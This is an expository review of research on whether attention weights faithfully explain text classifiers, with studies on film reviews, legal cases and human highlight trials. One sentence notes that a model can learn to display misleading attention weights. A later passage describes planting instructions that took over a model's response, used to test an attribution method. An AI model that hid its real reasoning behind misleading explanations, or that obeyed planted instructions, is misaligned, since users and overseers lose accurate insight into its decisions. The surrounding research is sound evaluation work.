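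This supports the idea that recurrent encoders spread the evidence around, but part of the difference has another cause. Random removal also flipped labels sooner in most of the networks without an encoder, which suggests that their decisions were more fragile in general. These networks were also less accurate, so a developer may have to give up some accuracy for weights that are easier to interpret. Removing the encoders from the HAN lowered accuracy from 74.6% to 73.1% on Yahoo Answers and from 56.9% to 51.2% on Amazon.

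Redundancy alone doesn't prove an explanation unfaithful. A HAN may add up praise from nine sentences and still predict five stars when it loses any one of them. Removing one sentence tests whether the label needs that sentence when all the others are present, so a highlighted sentence can fail this test and still have contributed to the label.

Redundancy can't fully explain why removing highly weighted sentences so rarely flips the label, though. Serrano and Smith tested all the rankings on the same documents and the same networks, so redundancy was the same for each. If the label flips after removing three sentences in gradient order, but only after removing six in weight order, the document was less redundant than the weight ranking suggested. The comparison between rankings is therefore stronger evidence against sentence weights than the low rate of flips.

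A developer can also tell the two causes apart. If dropping a sentence's vector doesn't change the label but deleting its text does, the information probably reached the label through neighbouring vectors. If neither changes the label, but deleting the sentence along with others that make the same point does, the document is redundant. Serrano and Smith didn't delete text from their HANs, so their results can't show how many of the top sentences would have mattered if their text had been deleted.

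### Would other weights give the same label?

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, changed the weights themselves. They reasoned that if a heat map explains a prediction, a very different heat map should lead to a different prediction. They studied word weights in networks with a single layer of attention, mostly on two-label tasks such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Their main encoder was a BiLSTM, a two-way recurrent network similar to the HAN's GRUs.

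Before changing any weights, they checked whether the words with large weights were also the ones whose deletion changed the output most. They compared the ranking by weight with the ranking by effect of deletion using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On IMDB, τ averaged about 0.3, so the rankings agreed on roughly 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. On a task that separates hockey posts from baseball posts, τ was only 0.05 for one class and 0.14 for the other.

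The encoder made a large difference here too. When Jain and Wallace compared the weights with gradients instead of with deletions, τ on IMDB was 0.37 with the BiLSTM and about 0.65 with a simple encoder that processes each word separately. They acknowledge that many irrelevant words could add noise and lower τ, but the same noise should affect the agreement between gradients and deletions, which was generally much higher.

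They then shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times, leaving the word vectors unchanged, and recorded the median change in the output. In one negative film review, "waste" had the largest weight, and the network gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. The median change in this probability after shuffling was 0.006. Across the datasets, the output changed similarly little for many texts with one very large weight.

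Finally, they searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals but change the output by no more than 0.01. For the same review, they found weights that emphasized "was" instead of "waste" and gave the same prediction. They measured the difference between two sets of weights by JS divergence, which can't exceed 0.69, and for many texts it came close to that limit. The main exception was hospital records that the network had labelled as diabetic, where a few words are strong evidence and moving weight away from them changed the output.

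Adversarial weights are easy to find because different weights can produce the same score. In the four-sentence example, the class score is 0.45. Giving sentence 2 a weight of 0.15, sentence 3 a weight of 0.85 and the others zero produces the same score, because 0.15 × 3.0 + 0.85 × 0 = 0.45. A display of these weights would highlight sentence 3, which has a value of zero.

A set of n weights that sum to one can vary in n − 1 independent ways. The probabilities of k labels depend on only k − 1 differences between class scores, so the weights can still vary in about n − k independent ways without changing any probability, as long as no weight goes below zero. That is 177 ways for an IMDB review with two possible labels and 179 words, the average length in these experiments, and four for a nine-sentence Yelp review with five possible ratings. With four sentences and five ratings, usually no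 other set of weights gives exactly the same probabilities, though some may come close. The adversarial result is therefore likely to be weaker for sentences than for words.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the altered weights. In a trained network, the weights come from a component that learned together with all the others. Jain and Wallace disconnected it and picked new weights for each text separately, so no network had produced their alternative heat maps. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one, so a second set of weights that gives the same output doesn't make the original set false.

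"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes four tests of whether attention can be used as an explanation. The simplest is to train the network with equal attention weights and see whether it performs worse. F1 fell by 2.3 points on IMDB and 6.9 on the diabetes records, but by less than one point on two news datasets. The paper drops the news datasets from the debate because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

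They also trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much the attention weights vary when nobody is trying to change them. The weights were quite stable on a set of short film-review sentences but varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the adversarial heat maps for those patients less impressive.

The most demanding test was to train an entire adversarial network to match the original network's predictions while using different weights, with one set of learned parameters for all texts. On IMDB, one such network had an F1 of 90.5, against 90.2 for the original. Its predictions differed from the original's by an average of 0.022, but the average divergence between the two networks' weights was 0.615, near the maximum. Wiegreffe and Pinter emphasise that trained adversaries are less extreme than those of Jain and Wallace. Still, this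 result seems to support much of Jain and Wallace's claim, since two complete networks can make nearly the same predictions and show very different heat maps.

The best argument for the original weights comes from the remaining test. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simpler classifier that looks at each word without context and combines its results using weights supplied from outside. They compared four sources of weights, with these F1 scores:

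| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film-review sentences | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 40.4 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 86.3 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 69.9 | 92.0 | 81.7 | 88.8 |
| Original network | 75.3 | 93.1 | 82.4 | 90.5 |
| Adversarial network | 50.3 | 93.2 | 59.2 | 70.0 |

The simple classifier did better with the original network's weights than with weights it learned itself. On both film-review datasets, it did worse with the adversarial weights than with equal weights, although the adversarial network was accurate. So the original weights tend to be larger for words that are informative about the label.

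Whether the original network relied on those words is a separate question. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that earlier work left "largely unanswered" whether large weights lead a model to its prediction.

Neither study tested sentence weights, so the effects they found could be larger or smaller in a HAN. The problem with encoders still applies, and the equal-weights test is easy to run on sentences. Attention added little to the HAN's accuracy on restaurant reviews, so it isn't clear that the weights there explain much about its decisions. The chunk weights in Liu and colleagues' hospital-coding network are a better candidate for an explanation, because that network did much worse without them.

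Deliberate deception is also possible. DeYoung and colleagues note that researchers have shown that a model can learn to display misleading weights.

### The dispute since 2019

DeYoung and colleagues repeated the comparison with deletion-based scores on all seven of their datasets, using word attention on top of a recurrent encoder. On film reviews, removing the words with the largest weights lowered the probability of the label by 0.129 on average, against 0.058 for random words. On each of the other six datasets, the advantage over random words was at most 0.024, and on one it was slightly negative. LIME scored higher than attention on every dataset, but a deletion test favours LIME because it also works by deleting words. The small gap between attention and random words doesn't depend on that comparison. DeYoung and colleagues also suspect that encoders are the cause.

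In more recent tests on Transformers, *Contribution Weights* removed tokens from the input of language models. Rankings that combined attention with information about the vectors predicted the damage better than raw attention did. In these tests, the paper's own measure, which multiplies attention by a measure of what each vector adds to the output, did best for every model, dataset and removal rate. These are weights inside the encoder rather than sentence weights, but Serrano and Smith had found the same pattern with their product ranking.

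Tests on hierarchical classifiers are rarer. *Explainable AI for Comprehensive Risk Assessment for Financial Reports* applies a HAN-style sentence layer to the management sections of company reports, with up to 350 sentences each, and predicts whether a company's risk is low, medium or high. As the most highly weighted sentences were removed, F1 fell steeply at first and then more gradually. We would expect this pattern if the weights identified important sentences. But removing any sentences gives the network less information, so the size of the fall is hard to interpret without knowing how far F1 falls when the same number of random sentences are removed.

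F1 is also an indirect measure of faithfulness, because it compares the network's labels with the correct ones, while faithfulness concerns the network's own decisions, right or wrong. If removing sentences turns ten correct labels into errors and ten errors into correct labels, F1 may hardly change even though twenty decisions have flipped.

A network's accuracy doesn't show how faithful its explanations are. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained LegalBERT, a version of BERT for legal text, on 9,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, both with and without an extra loss term intended to reduce social stereotypes. The version with the extra term classified cases equally well, but the sufficiency of its explanations was worse in all five training runs. A control in which they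 shuffled the word pairs behind the extra term had the same effect. They used SHAP rather than attention, but developers who retrain a classifier should probably test attention explanations again too, even if its accuracy hasn't changed.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, defend attention as an explanation and argue that the formal arguments against it are wrong. They isolate the part of a Transformer's attention that affects its output, which they call efficient attention, and report that it gives minimally necessary and sufficient conditions for predicting the output on tasks that require context. Their defence applies only to this filtered attention, so it doesn't justify displaying the raw weights. It also concerns the matrices inside a Transformer rather than a single row of pooling weights.

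Lopardo and colleagues note that both sides of the 2019 dispute relied mainly on experiments, and they cite a later overview arguing that the usefulness of attention as an explanation depends heavily on the task. The diabetes results fit this view, since a few decisive words made the weights behave much more as people expect.

The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that a prediction may have several plausible explanations, and Wiegreffe and Pinter confirm that very different weights can accompany the same predictions. They disagree mostly about how much an explanation has to rule out. The removal tests matter more for the dependence claim than this disagreement does. In those tests, the weights usually did better than chance but worse than rankings that also use the vectors. *Order in the Court* (2021) repeats earlier researchers' question of why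 anyone should worry about whether attention is faithful when methods designed to measure the importance of an input already exist.

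## Do the weights match what people would mark, and do the highlights help them?

Removal tests measure how much a network depends on a sentence. Only people can judge whether the sentence is good evidence, or whether highlighting it makes a document easier to work with. Their judgments don't measure faithfulness, because a highlight can accurately show that the network relied on a sentence that is bad evidence.

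Agreement with people is still worth measuring, because someone who has to check a prediction needs passages that make sense as reasons. If other tests have shown the highlights are faithful, a poor match with experts also suggests the network reaches its answers for the wrong reasons. Much of the research uses cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and lawyers can judge which facts in them matter.

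### A beating in Kharkiv

In the police violence case that Chalkidis and colleagues used to display their HAN's weights, the weights partly match what a person would mark. The court had found a violation of Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. The first four facts received large weights. The first seems irrelevant, and a lawyer would probably mark only the other three, which describe a beating that lasted several hours, the applicant's complaint, a forensic examination and a diagnosis of concussion.

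The word weights were mixed too. "Concussion", "bruises" and "damaged" had high weights, but so did "Kharkiv" and the names of the city's district police station and prosecutor's office. Chalkidis and colleagues thought this might indicate bias. If complaints against the police in one city often succeed, the city's name helps predict the outcome, but it is no reason to find that this applicant suffered inhuman treatment.

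To see how much such clues helped the classifiers, the researchers replaced every name their software recognised with a tag, so that "Kharkiv" became "LOCATION", and retrained the classifiers. The HAN's F1 score barely changed, from 80.5 to 80.2, while HIER-BERT's fell from 82.0 to 80.1. A HAN can therefore do about as well without names. But the second HAN was trained on different text, so its score can't show whether the first one relied on "Kharkiv" in this case. A more direct test would be to hide the name and run the original network again.

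### What the accuracy scores measured

The labels behind the F1 scores of around 80 have a serious problem. Those scores looked impressive in 2019, when a simpler classifier based on counts of words and short phrases scored 71.8 on the same cases. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome Classification*, later checked the cases labelled as non-violations. Only 652 of the 3,549 in the training set, and 382 of the 1,024 in the test set, were cases where the court had found no violation.

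Most of the mislabelled cases were inadmissible, so the court never decided whether a violation had occurred. In others the court did find a violation, but its conclusion didn't contain the keywords the labelling software looked for. A classifier could score well partly by recognising inadmissible cases, although admissibility is a different legal question. The old scores can still be used to compare networks trained on the same labels, but they don't reliably measure how well any network predicts violations. The errors may also have affected the highlights, since a network that has learned to recognise inadmissible cases could give large weights to facts that are irrelevant to whether there was a violation.

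Namazov and colleagues built a new dataset from decisions up to December 2025, with 1,573 cases of each kind. They trained LegalBERT on it in a hierarchical setup modelled on HIER-BERT and got an F1 of 0.77, or 77 on the scale used above. The cases and labels differ from those used in 2019, so this score doesn't mean that the newer classifier is worse than the 2019 ones.

### Good scores, broken snippets

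Namazov and colleagues then compared several ways of extracting rationales from this classifier. They concentrated on two:

- MaRC learns a mask for each document. It tries to hide as much text as possible while keeping the prediction, and to choose passages whose removal would change the prediction.
- ISR applies several scoring methods to a document, including attention, gradients and LIME, and keeps the rationale that changes the output most when hidden.

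They also scored each of ISR's ingredients separately. These include attention weights, but the weights are on tokens, not on sentences or chunks, so the results are only indirect evidence about sentence weights.

The table shows some of the scores. Normalised sufficiency is the share of the network's confidence that the rationale preserves, on a scale where a blank document scores 0 and the full text scores 1. Normalised comprehensiveness is the drop in confidence from removing the rationale, as a share of the drop from blanking out the whole document. Higher is better in every row except the last.

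| | Random | Attention | Attention × gradient | ISR | MaRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised sufficiency | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Normalised comprehensiveness | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| F1 from the rationale alone | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| F1 without the rationale | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.44 |

Attention does no better than random selection in the first two rows. In the third row it scores highest of all the methods tested, and its 0.73 is close to the 0.77 the classifier reaches with the full text.

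These results are compatible because the first two rows measure confidence and the others count correct labels. Suppose the network gives "violation" a probability of 0.9 for the full text, 0.5 for a blank page and 0.6 for the rationale alone. The full text raises the probability by 0.4 over the blank page and the rationale raises it by only 0.1, so the normalised sufficiency is 0.25. The predicted label is still "violation", so F1 is unaffected.

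Attention also did best when Namazov and colleagues deleted the top-ranked tokens and retrained the classifier to see how far its performance fell. This may mean that attention finds text that is informative about the outcome, as Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiment with the simple classifier also suggested. That is different from finding the text that this network's confidence depends on. The methods selected different amounts of text, so the scores in the table aren't perfectly comparable.

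A legal expert read the facts of ten cases about the right to a fair trial or the right to private and family life. The expert knew that the court had found a violation in each case and extracted the passages that supported this outcome. For each case, a second expert saw only the passages chosen by the first expert, by MaRC and by ISR, and judged whether each set supported a violation and whether it was enough to conclude that one had occurred. ISR's passages met neither criterion in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's met neither in seven.

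Many of the extracted passages were hardly readable. Namazov and colleagues print the 25 fragments that ISR extracted from *Malayevy v. Russia*. The fragments include "in moscow . 9 . on 10", and more than half contain a paragraph number with a few words on either side. The first expert had mostly marked whole paragraphs or long continuous parts of them. These human rationales totalled 3,959 tokens and MaRC's 5,183, so too little text wasn't the reason MaRC failed.

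MaRC had the best scores for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but a lawyer rejected most of what it extracted. If those scores are right, the network relies on text that a lawyer can't accept as a reason. But the rejections may be partly due to how the methods cut up the text. The second expert noted that fragments sometimes left out key terms that came just before or after them. Showing whole sentences would avoid this, and would probably look more convincing even if the network's reasons were no better.

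Ten cases and one judge are a small basis for general conclusions. Namazov and colleagues explain that the expert's work had already cost thousands of euros. They tried three language models as cheaper judges. The best, Llama 3.1, had an agreement score of 0.40 with the expert on sufficiency (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.71), where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All three were open models from 2023 and 2024, so these results are little guide to how well current models would do.

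### Lawyers disagree with each other

A poor match between the weights and the text one lawyer marked would matter less if another lawyer would have marked different text. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (*From Dissonance to Insights*, 2023) asked two experts in human rights law to work through the same 40 cases. For each article the applicant said the state had violated, the experts predicted the outcome and highlighted the text that made their prediction more likely. This gave 76 case-article pairs.

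The two experts' agreement on which words to highlight averaged 0.24 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The highest score for any pair was 0.56, and three pairs scored below zero. One expert marked 485 words per pair and the other 373, in cases that averaged 2,764 words.

Some of the disagreement came from the task rather than the law. The experts said they needed to know whether an allegation was the main one or subsidiary. Agreement averaged only 0.09 on allegations missing from the court's database, which tend to be subsidiary, compared with 0.28 on the rest. It was also lower for Article 6, on fair trials, which has many parts that the task didn't distinguish. Clearer instructions might increase agreement, though some legal questions have more than one defensible answer.

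Xu and colleagues compared the same highlights with the words that mattered most to several classifiers. The simpler classifiers were BERT-based models similar to the HAN, with attention over tokens and over chunks of the case. Agreement was about 0.11 to 0.12 with one expert and 0.09 to 0.10 with the other. These figures come from integrated gradients, a method that estimates each word's effect on the output, so they don't show how well the attention weights match the experts' highlights.

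Agreement between the experts averaged only 0.24, so a method that copied one expert's highlights exactly would average only 0.24 against the other's. The classifiers still fall well short of that. Giving them the text of the relevant article raised one measure of F1 from about 66 to 74 but left their agreement with the experts almost unchanged. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models "might be right for the wrong reasons", although the gradients could also be an inaccurate guide to what the models used.

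Measured agreement also depends on the size of the highlighted unit. If two lawyers mark different halves of the same paragraph, they agree completely when a researcher compares paragraphs and not at all when the researcher compares words. Scores for sentences will tend to fall in between, so a HAN's fact weights could match a lawyer's choices better than its word weights do without being any more faithful.

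### Choosing sentences from film reviews

The most direct comparison between sentence weights and the sentences people would mark comes from film reviews. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis*, Bacco, Cimino and colleagues (2021) built two classifiers that predict whether an IMDB review is positive or negative, then select sentences from the review to explain the prediction.

The first classifier is hierarchical. One Transformer turns each sentence into a vector, and a small second Transformer mixes information between the sentences. A sentence's score is the average of its attention weights in the second Transformer. Unlike a HAN's pooling weights, these weights come from inside the encoder. The second classifier predicts the sentiment of each sentence separately and averages the probabilities to label the review. It ranks sentences by how strongly they support that label.

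Four people read 150 reviews and chose the three most important of up to 15 sentences in each. They could see whether each review was positive or negative. Both classifiers had labelled all the reviews correctly, so the results don't cover explanations of mistakes. The four people agreed moderately well, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) of 0.61 on the 100 reviews from the test set and 0.47 on the 50 from the training set.

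To score a classifier, Bacco and colleagues counted the sentences in a review that a minimum number of people, such as two, had chosen. They took the same number of sentences from the top of the classifier's ranking and calculated the percentage that matched. If three of 15 sentences had met the minimum, random picks would match 20% of the time. The table gives the results for the test reviews.

| | Label accuracy | Chosen by at least 1 person | At least 2 | At least 3 |
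|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention between sentences | 92.6% | 53.8% | 49.2% | 46.6% |
| The same, with padding masked and positions added | 92.7% | 70.3% | 63.7% | 55.6% |
| Sentences classified separately | 93.5% | 70.7% | 65.2% | 55.2% |

The difference between the first two rows comes from how the two versions of the hierarchical classifier handle padding and sentence position. The classifier always takes 15 sentences, so Bacco and colleagues padded shorter reviews with empty ones. In the basic version, the second Transformer could attend to the padding, and in one 13-sentence review the two empty sentences ranked fourth and fifth. The improved version masks the padding and adds information about each sentence's position.

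These changes raised the match with people by 9 to 16 points and left accuracy almost the same. Bacco and colleagues removed empty sentences before scoring the rankings, so the basic version must also have ranked the real sentences differently. A developer looking only at accuracy would have had no reason to prefer either version, but users would have seen quite different explanations.

With the changes, attention matched people's choices about as well as separate classification on the test reviews. On the training reviews it matched them better (63.5% against 57.8% for sentences chosen by at least two people). The comparison slightly favours attention, because the second Transformer has two layers and Bacco and colleagues report the result from whichever layer, or the average of both, matched people best.

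Overlap is a strict measure because a review may contain more than three sentences of good evidence. In one negative review, the separate classifier picked none of the sentences people had chosen, but its three were just as negative. Bacco and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which people labelled each selected sentence as positive, negative or neutral without seeing the rest of the review or the prediction. A classifier scores 100% if all its sentences match its prediction and 50% if they are all neutral. The separate classifier scored 92.7%, the improved attention version 86.5% and the basic one 78.3%.

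One of the sentences that seemed neutral was "You'll be glad you did," which followed "Do yourself a favor and avoid this movie at all costs" in the review. A network that mixes information between sentences can give the neutral-seeming sentence a large weight for good reason, but a reader who sees it alone learns nothing. Bacco and colleagues say that separate classification has an advantage in both this test and the first because its task is close to the one they gave people.

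### Do highlights help people work?

How well a display matches the sentences experts would mark does not show whether it saves them time. Finding that out requires giving people the highlights and measuring what they do.

In *Scalable and Explainable Legal Prediction*, Branting, Pfeifer and colleagues (2021) trained an attention network to predict decisions in disputes over internet domain names, in which a panel decides whether to transfer a name to the person who complained. They then highlighted case text according to the network's attention weights. The network could predict decisions, but in an evaluation with 61 people, the highlights did not demonstrably improve the speed or accuracy of human decisions.

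Norkute, Herger and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Explainable AI*, got a much more encouraging result with a different kind of network. At the publisher Thomson Reuters, legally trained editors summarise the allegations in new court cases. A neural summariser now writes the first draft, and the editors check it against a document of 10 to 100 pages. For each word of the draft, the summariser gives a weight to every word of the source. Norkute and colleagues averaged these weights across the summary and showed them as shades of blue. For comparison, they tested "source highlights", which mark the sentences whose wording overlaps most with the summary, without using the network.

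Only two editors took part. In the first round, both checked the same 22 summaries, 11 with attention highlights and 11 without, but the summaries highlighted for one editor were not highlighted for the other. Three weeks later, they repeated the procedure with source highlights and new cases. The table gives the median seconds per case.

| | Attention highlights | None (round 1) | Source highlights | None (round 2) |
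|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editor 1 | 73.3 | 131.7 | 117.0 | 72.2 |
| Editor 2 | 83.5 | 170.7 | 129.5 | 128.0 |

Across both editors, attention highlights cut the median time from 148 to 83 seconds, while source highlights made almost no difference. But the times without highlights varied a lot. Editor 1 was as fast with no highlights in the second round as with attention highlights in the first. Practice or easier cases could explain that, and with only two editors it is hard to tell how much of the first round's gain would last.

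In interviews, both editors said attention highlights made them more confident in the summaries. The pale blue covered so much of the text that they felt the software had looked at the whole case. One editor saw no highlighted injuries and felt sure there were none, because "if injuries were there they'd been caught by light blue".

This confidence wasn't fully justified. The summariser had processed only the first 4,800 tokens of each case, and widespread pale shading mainly means that the weights are spread out, not that anything has been checked. Norkute and colleagues didn't have independent reviewers rate the edited summaries, so we can't tell from the study whether the editors missed more errors when they worked faster. The highlights did help an editor notice and correct at least one error, in a summary that described an insurance case as a car accident.

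### The larger trial with law students

*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) tested the same summariser on 206 students from nine American law schools, this time measuring quality as well as speed. Every student read the same three legal complaints, about racial discrimination at work, a company's operating agreement and debt collection. They answered factual questions with the text in front of them, rated whether the plaintiff should win, and explained why.

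The researchers randomly assigned students to four groups: no help, a one-sentence summary, attention highlights, or both. Students without help took 1,338 seconds on average, and those with highlights alone took 941, about 30% less. The summary alone saved no time. Students with both were faster than those with no help but slower than those with highlights alone.

Accuracy was similar in all four groups, ranging from 85.4% to 87.7%. The help students received also didn't affect how they rated the plaintiff's case, how long their explanations were, or how likely they were to scroll to the end. This is much better evidence than the study of two editors, although Nielsen and colleagues had not specified the main comparisons of speed in advance. They had also chosen complaints for which two lawyers considered the summariser's output good enough to publish (58 out of 100), so the study doesn't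 show what highlights do when the network gets a case wrong.

It is not clear why the highlights saved time. Students with highlights did no better on the questions whose answers were shaded, which is evidence against the idea that the shading led them to the answers, though they might still have answered those questions faster. Overconfidence doesn't seem to be the reason, because Nielsen and colleagues asked 68 of the students how well they thought they had done and found no significant differences between the groups.

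An earlier analysis of the experiment, *Effects of XAI on Legal Process* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2023), examined how the students read, using a second-by-second record of which lines were on each student's screen. It compared students who had a summary with those who also had highlights. In all three complaints, both groups divided their time between the parts of the document in almost the same way, and neither group's pattern closely followed the highlights. In one complaint, students with highlights moved through the text more uniformly.

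This is reassuring about the worry that readers will skip sentences that aren't highlighted in blue. But the method can't detect whether someone looks at the highlighted sentence or the one below it, because a screen shows many lines at once. The analysis also leaves out the group with highlights alone, which had the largest gain in speed.

### Why the results differ

Branting (2020) argues in *Explanation in Hybrid, Two-Stage Models of Legal Prediction* that no single standard determines whether an explanation is useful, and that different legal tasks need different kinds of explanation. The three sets of results fit this view. An editor checking a summary, or a student looking for a company's address, will recognise what they are searching for when they find it. A highlight can shorten the search even if the network gave the passage a large weight for a strange reason.

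Someone deciding a dispute has to find the evidence and then weigh it. A highlight helps less with the weighing, partly because it doesn't show which side the passage supports.

The networks that produced the highlights were also trained differently from a document classifier. The study by Norkute and colleagues and both papers by Nielsen and colleagues used a summariser trained on 800,000 court cases and their editor-written summaries. This training rewarded it for finding the allegations that legal readers look for. A classifier like the one Branting and colleagues used learns from case outcomes, and it can predict them from anything that correlates with them, including the name of a city. The time savings are therefore not evidence that a HAN's sentence weights would help anyone.

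Chance may account for some of the difference. People vary a lot in how quickly they work, so a study of 61 people could easily miss a 10% gain, while a 30% saving among 206 students is much easier to detect. "Did not demonstrably improve" is therefore consistent with a modest benefit.

Neither Norkute and colleagues nor Nielsen and colleagues showed participants highlights in random places, so it is hard to know how much of the time saved depended on where the highlights were. Some of the saving might have come simply from breaking up a long page of text, in which case the network's weights would have contributed little.

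## How else can the sentences behind a decision be found?

Sentence weights require no extra computation, since a HAN already computes them. The alternatives need extra runs of the classifier, a redesigned classifier or people's time, and they don't all produce the same kind of result.

| Approach | Extra cost | What the design guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Delete sentences and rerun the classifier | Several runs for every new document | The recorded changes are real effects of the deletions |
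| Select sentences, then predict from those alone | A new classifier | Unselected text can't reach the final prediction, if nothing mixes the sentences first |
| Train the weights on human marks | People have to mark evidence in the training documents | Nothing about what the decision depends on |
| Train a cheap predictor of deletion effects or of human marks | Tens of thousands of runs, or human marks, but only once | Nothing, so the predictor needs its own tests |

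### Deleting one sentence at a time

The simplest method is to delete each sentence in turn, rerun the classifier, and record how far the probability of the original label falls. This takes one extra run per sentence, so nine for a short review and 350 for a long company report. It directly measures how much the decision depends on each sentence, although deleting a sentence can make the remaining text read oddly.

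Prasad, Dkaki and Boughanem (2024), in *Explanation Extraction from Hierarchical Classification Frameworks for Long Legal Documents*, adapted this idea to hierarchical classifiers. Their classifiers cut an Indian Supreme Court case into chunks of 512 tokens, encode each chunk with a Transformer, and combine the chunk vectors with a two-way GRU to predict "accepted" or "rejected". Their method, Ob-HEx, works from the top down:

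1. Run the classifier on the whole case and note the predicted label.
2. Replace one chunk's vector with zeros and recompute the loss for that label. If the label's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51, so the chunk's impact is about 0.4. Do this for every chunk.
3. Rescale the impacts so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, and add 0.01 to each.
4. Mask the sentences of each chunk one at a time, measure the rise in loss in the same way, and multiply it by the chunk's score.
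5. Rescale again and keep the top 10% or 15% of sentences.

This saves computation because masking a sentence only requires rerunning its own chunk. But the loss in step 4 comes from the chunk-level Transformer, which Prasad and colleagues trained separately to predict the outcome from a single chunk. A sentence's score therefore measures its effect on that chunk's prediction, which may differ from its effect on the label of the whole case. Another weakness is that the rescaling, like the softmax, always gives some chunk the top score, even if hiding any one chunk would hardly matter.

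Prasad and colleagues compared the selected sentences with passages that five legal experts had marked in 56 cases. On a measure of word overlap (ROUGE-1), Ob-HEx scored 2.4 points higher on average than an earlier method that uses the classifier's output probabilities. When they limited both methods to 512 words, the average gain shrank to 0.6 points, and Ob-HEx did worse for two of the five experts.

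Overlap with experts measures plausibility, which can mislead. When Prasad and colleagues applied Ob-HEx to a second, more accurate classifier, the explanations overlapped less with the marks of all five experts. They point out that this classifier was trained on whole cases and the other only on the final parts of cases, so the two focus on different passages. Ob-HEx may therefore have described both classifiers equally well.

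### Why single deletions miss redundant evidence

Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, give an example from fact-checking in which either of two sentences is enough to support the claim that Joan Crawford had four marriages. One sentence in the document says that she married four times. The next says that her first three marriages ended in divorce and the last with her husband's death.

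Suppose a classifier gives "supported" a probability of 0.95 if at least one of the two sentences is present, and 0.50 if both are missing. Deleting either one leaves the probability at 0.95, so both get a score of zero, the same as an irrelevant sentence about Crawford's relationship with her children. Their effect shows up only when both are deleted, and a long document has too many combinations of sentences to test them all.

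Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, test random combinations instead. They designed the method to find which parts of a supplied text led a language model to make a statement. To apply it to a classifier, a developer can use the probability of the label in place of the probability of the statement:

1. Delete a random subset of the sentences, giving each a 50% chance of being left out.
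2. Run the model and record the probability p of its original output.
3. Repeat, for example 32 times.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts log(p / (1 − p)) from which sentences were present. Each sentence's coefficient is its score.

Step 4 uses a logarithm because a linear model can predict values below 0 or above 1, which probabilities can't take. The Crawford example is easier to follow with plain probabilities. The probability is always 0.95 when the first marriage sentence is present, and averages 0.725 when it is missing (0.95 half of the time and 0.50 the other half). The first sentence's coefficient is the difference, 0.225, and the second sentence gets the same, so both now stand out from the irrelevant sentences.

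The linear model is still only an approximation. It predicts that deleting one marriage sentence will lower the classifier's output by 0.225, but deleting it doesn't lower the output at all. The scores are good for finding the sentences that matter, but they don't reliably predict the effect of deleting a particular sentence.

In one example, ContextCite scores 98 sentences with only 32 runs, normally too few to determine 98 coefficients. It assumes that only a few sentences matter and fits the coefficients with LASSO, which sets most of them to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that this assumption largely holds for statements in summaries and answers to questions. It is less plausible for a long review in which every sentence adds a little praise.

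With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat single deletions, gradients, text similarity and averaged attention on three datasets and two language models. Averaged attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so a good result for attention on one model is weak evidence that it will work well on another.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested ContextCite on cases where they knew which text had caused the response. They planted instructions that took over the model's response, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. The developer of a document classifier could run a similar test by adding a sentence known to flip the label.

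### Selecting sentences before predicting

A classifier can also make its decision from a few selected sentences, so they don't have to be identified afterwards. Glockner and colleagues run BERT on each sentence separately, together with the claim or question, and get a score for every label. The highest score across all sentences determines the label, and the sentence it came from is the explanation.

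This classifier's training data didn't label which sentences were evidence. Each sentence's prediction has its own loss, and the total loss is a weighted average of these, with weights from a softmax over the sentences' top scores. Suppose one sentence leads to the right label with a loss of 0.1 and another leads to the wrong label with a loss of 2.3. Training can reduce the total by raising the first sentence's score relative to the second's, so informative sentences end up with high scores.

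Because the classifier processes each sentence alone, deleting all the unselected sentences is guaranteed to leave the label and its score exactly the same. Deleting the selected sentence might not change the label either, since the other marriage sentence could take its place. In the terms of the removal tests, the selection is sufficient but not necessarily comprehensive.

The table shows the percentage of labels each version got right. MultiRC contains questions that should require at least two sentences to answer.

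| | Fact-checking (FEVER) | MultiRC | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 90.2 | 67.7 | 90.1 |
| Single sentence, no human marks | 90.1 | 66.8 | 60.6 |
| Single sentence, trained with human marks | 90.7 | 69.1 | 85.8 |

On film reviews, the version without human marks did only a little better than guessing. Reviewers often praise the actors and then pan the film, so a single sentence may not reflect the overall verdict. MILNET also makes a separate prediction for each sentence, but it averages these predictions, so positive and negative sentences can offset each other.

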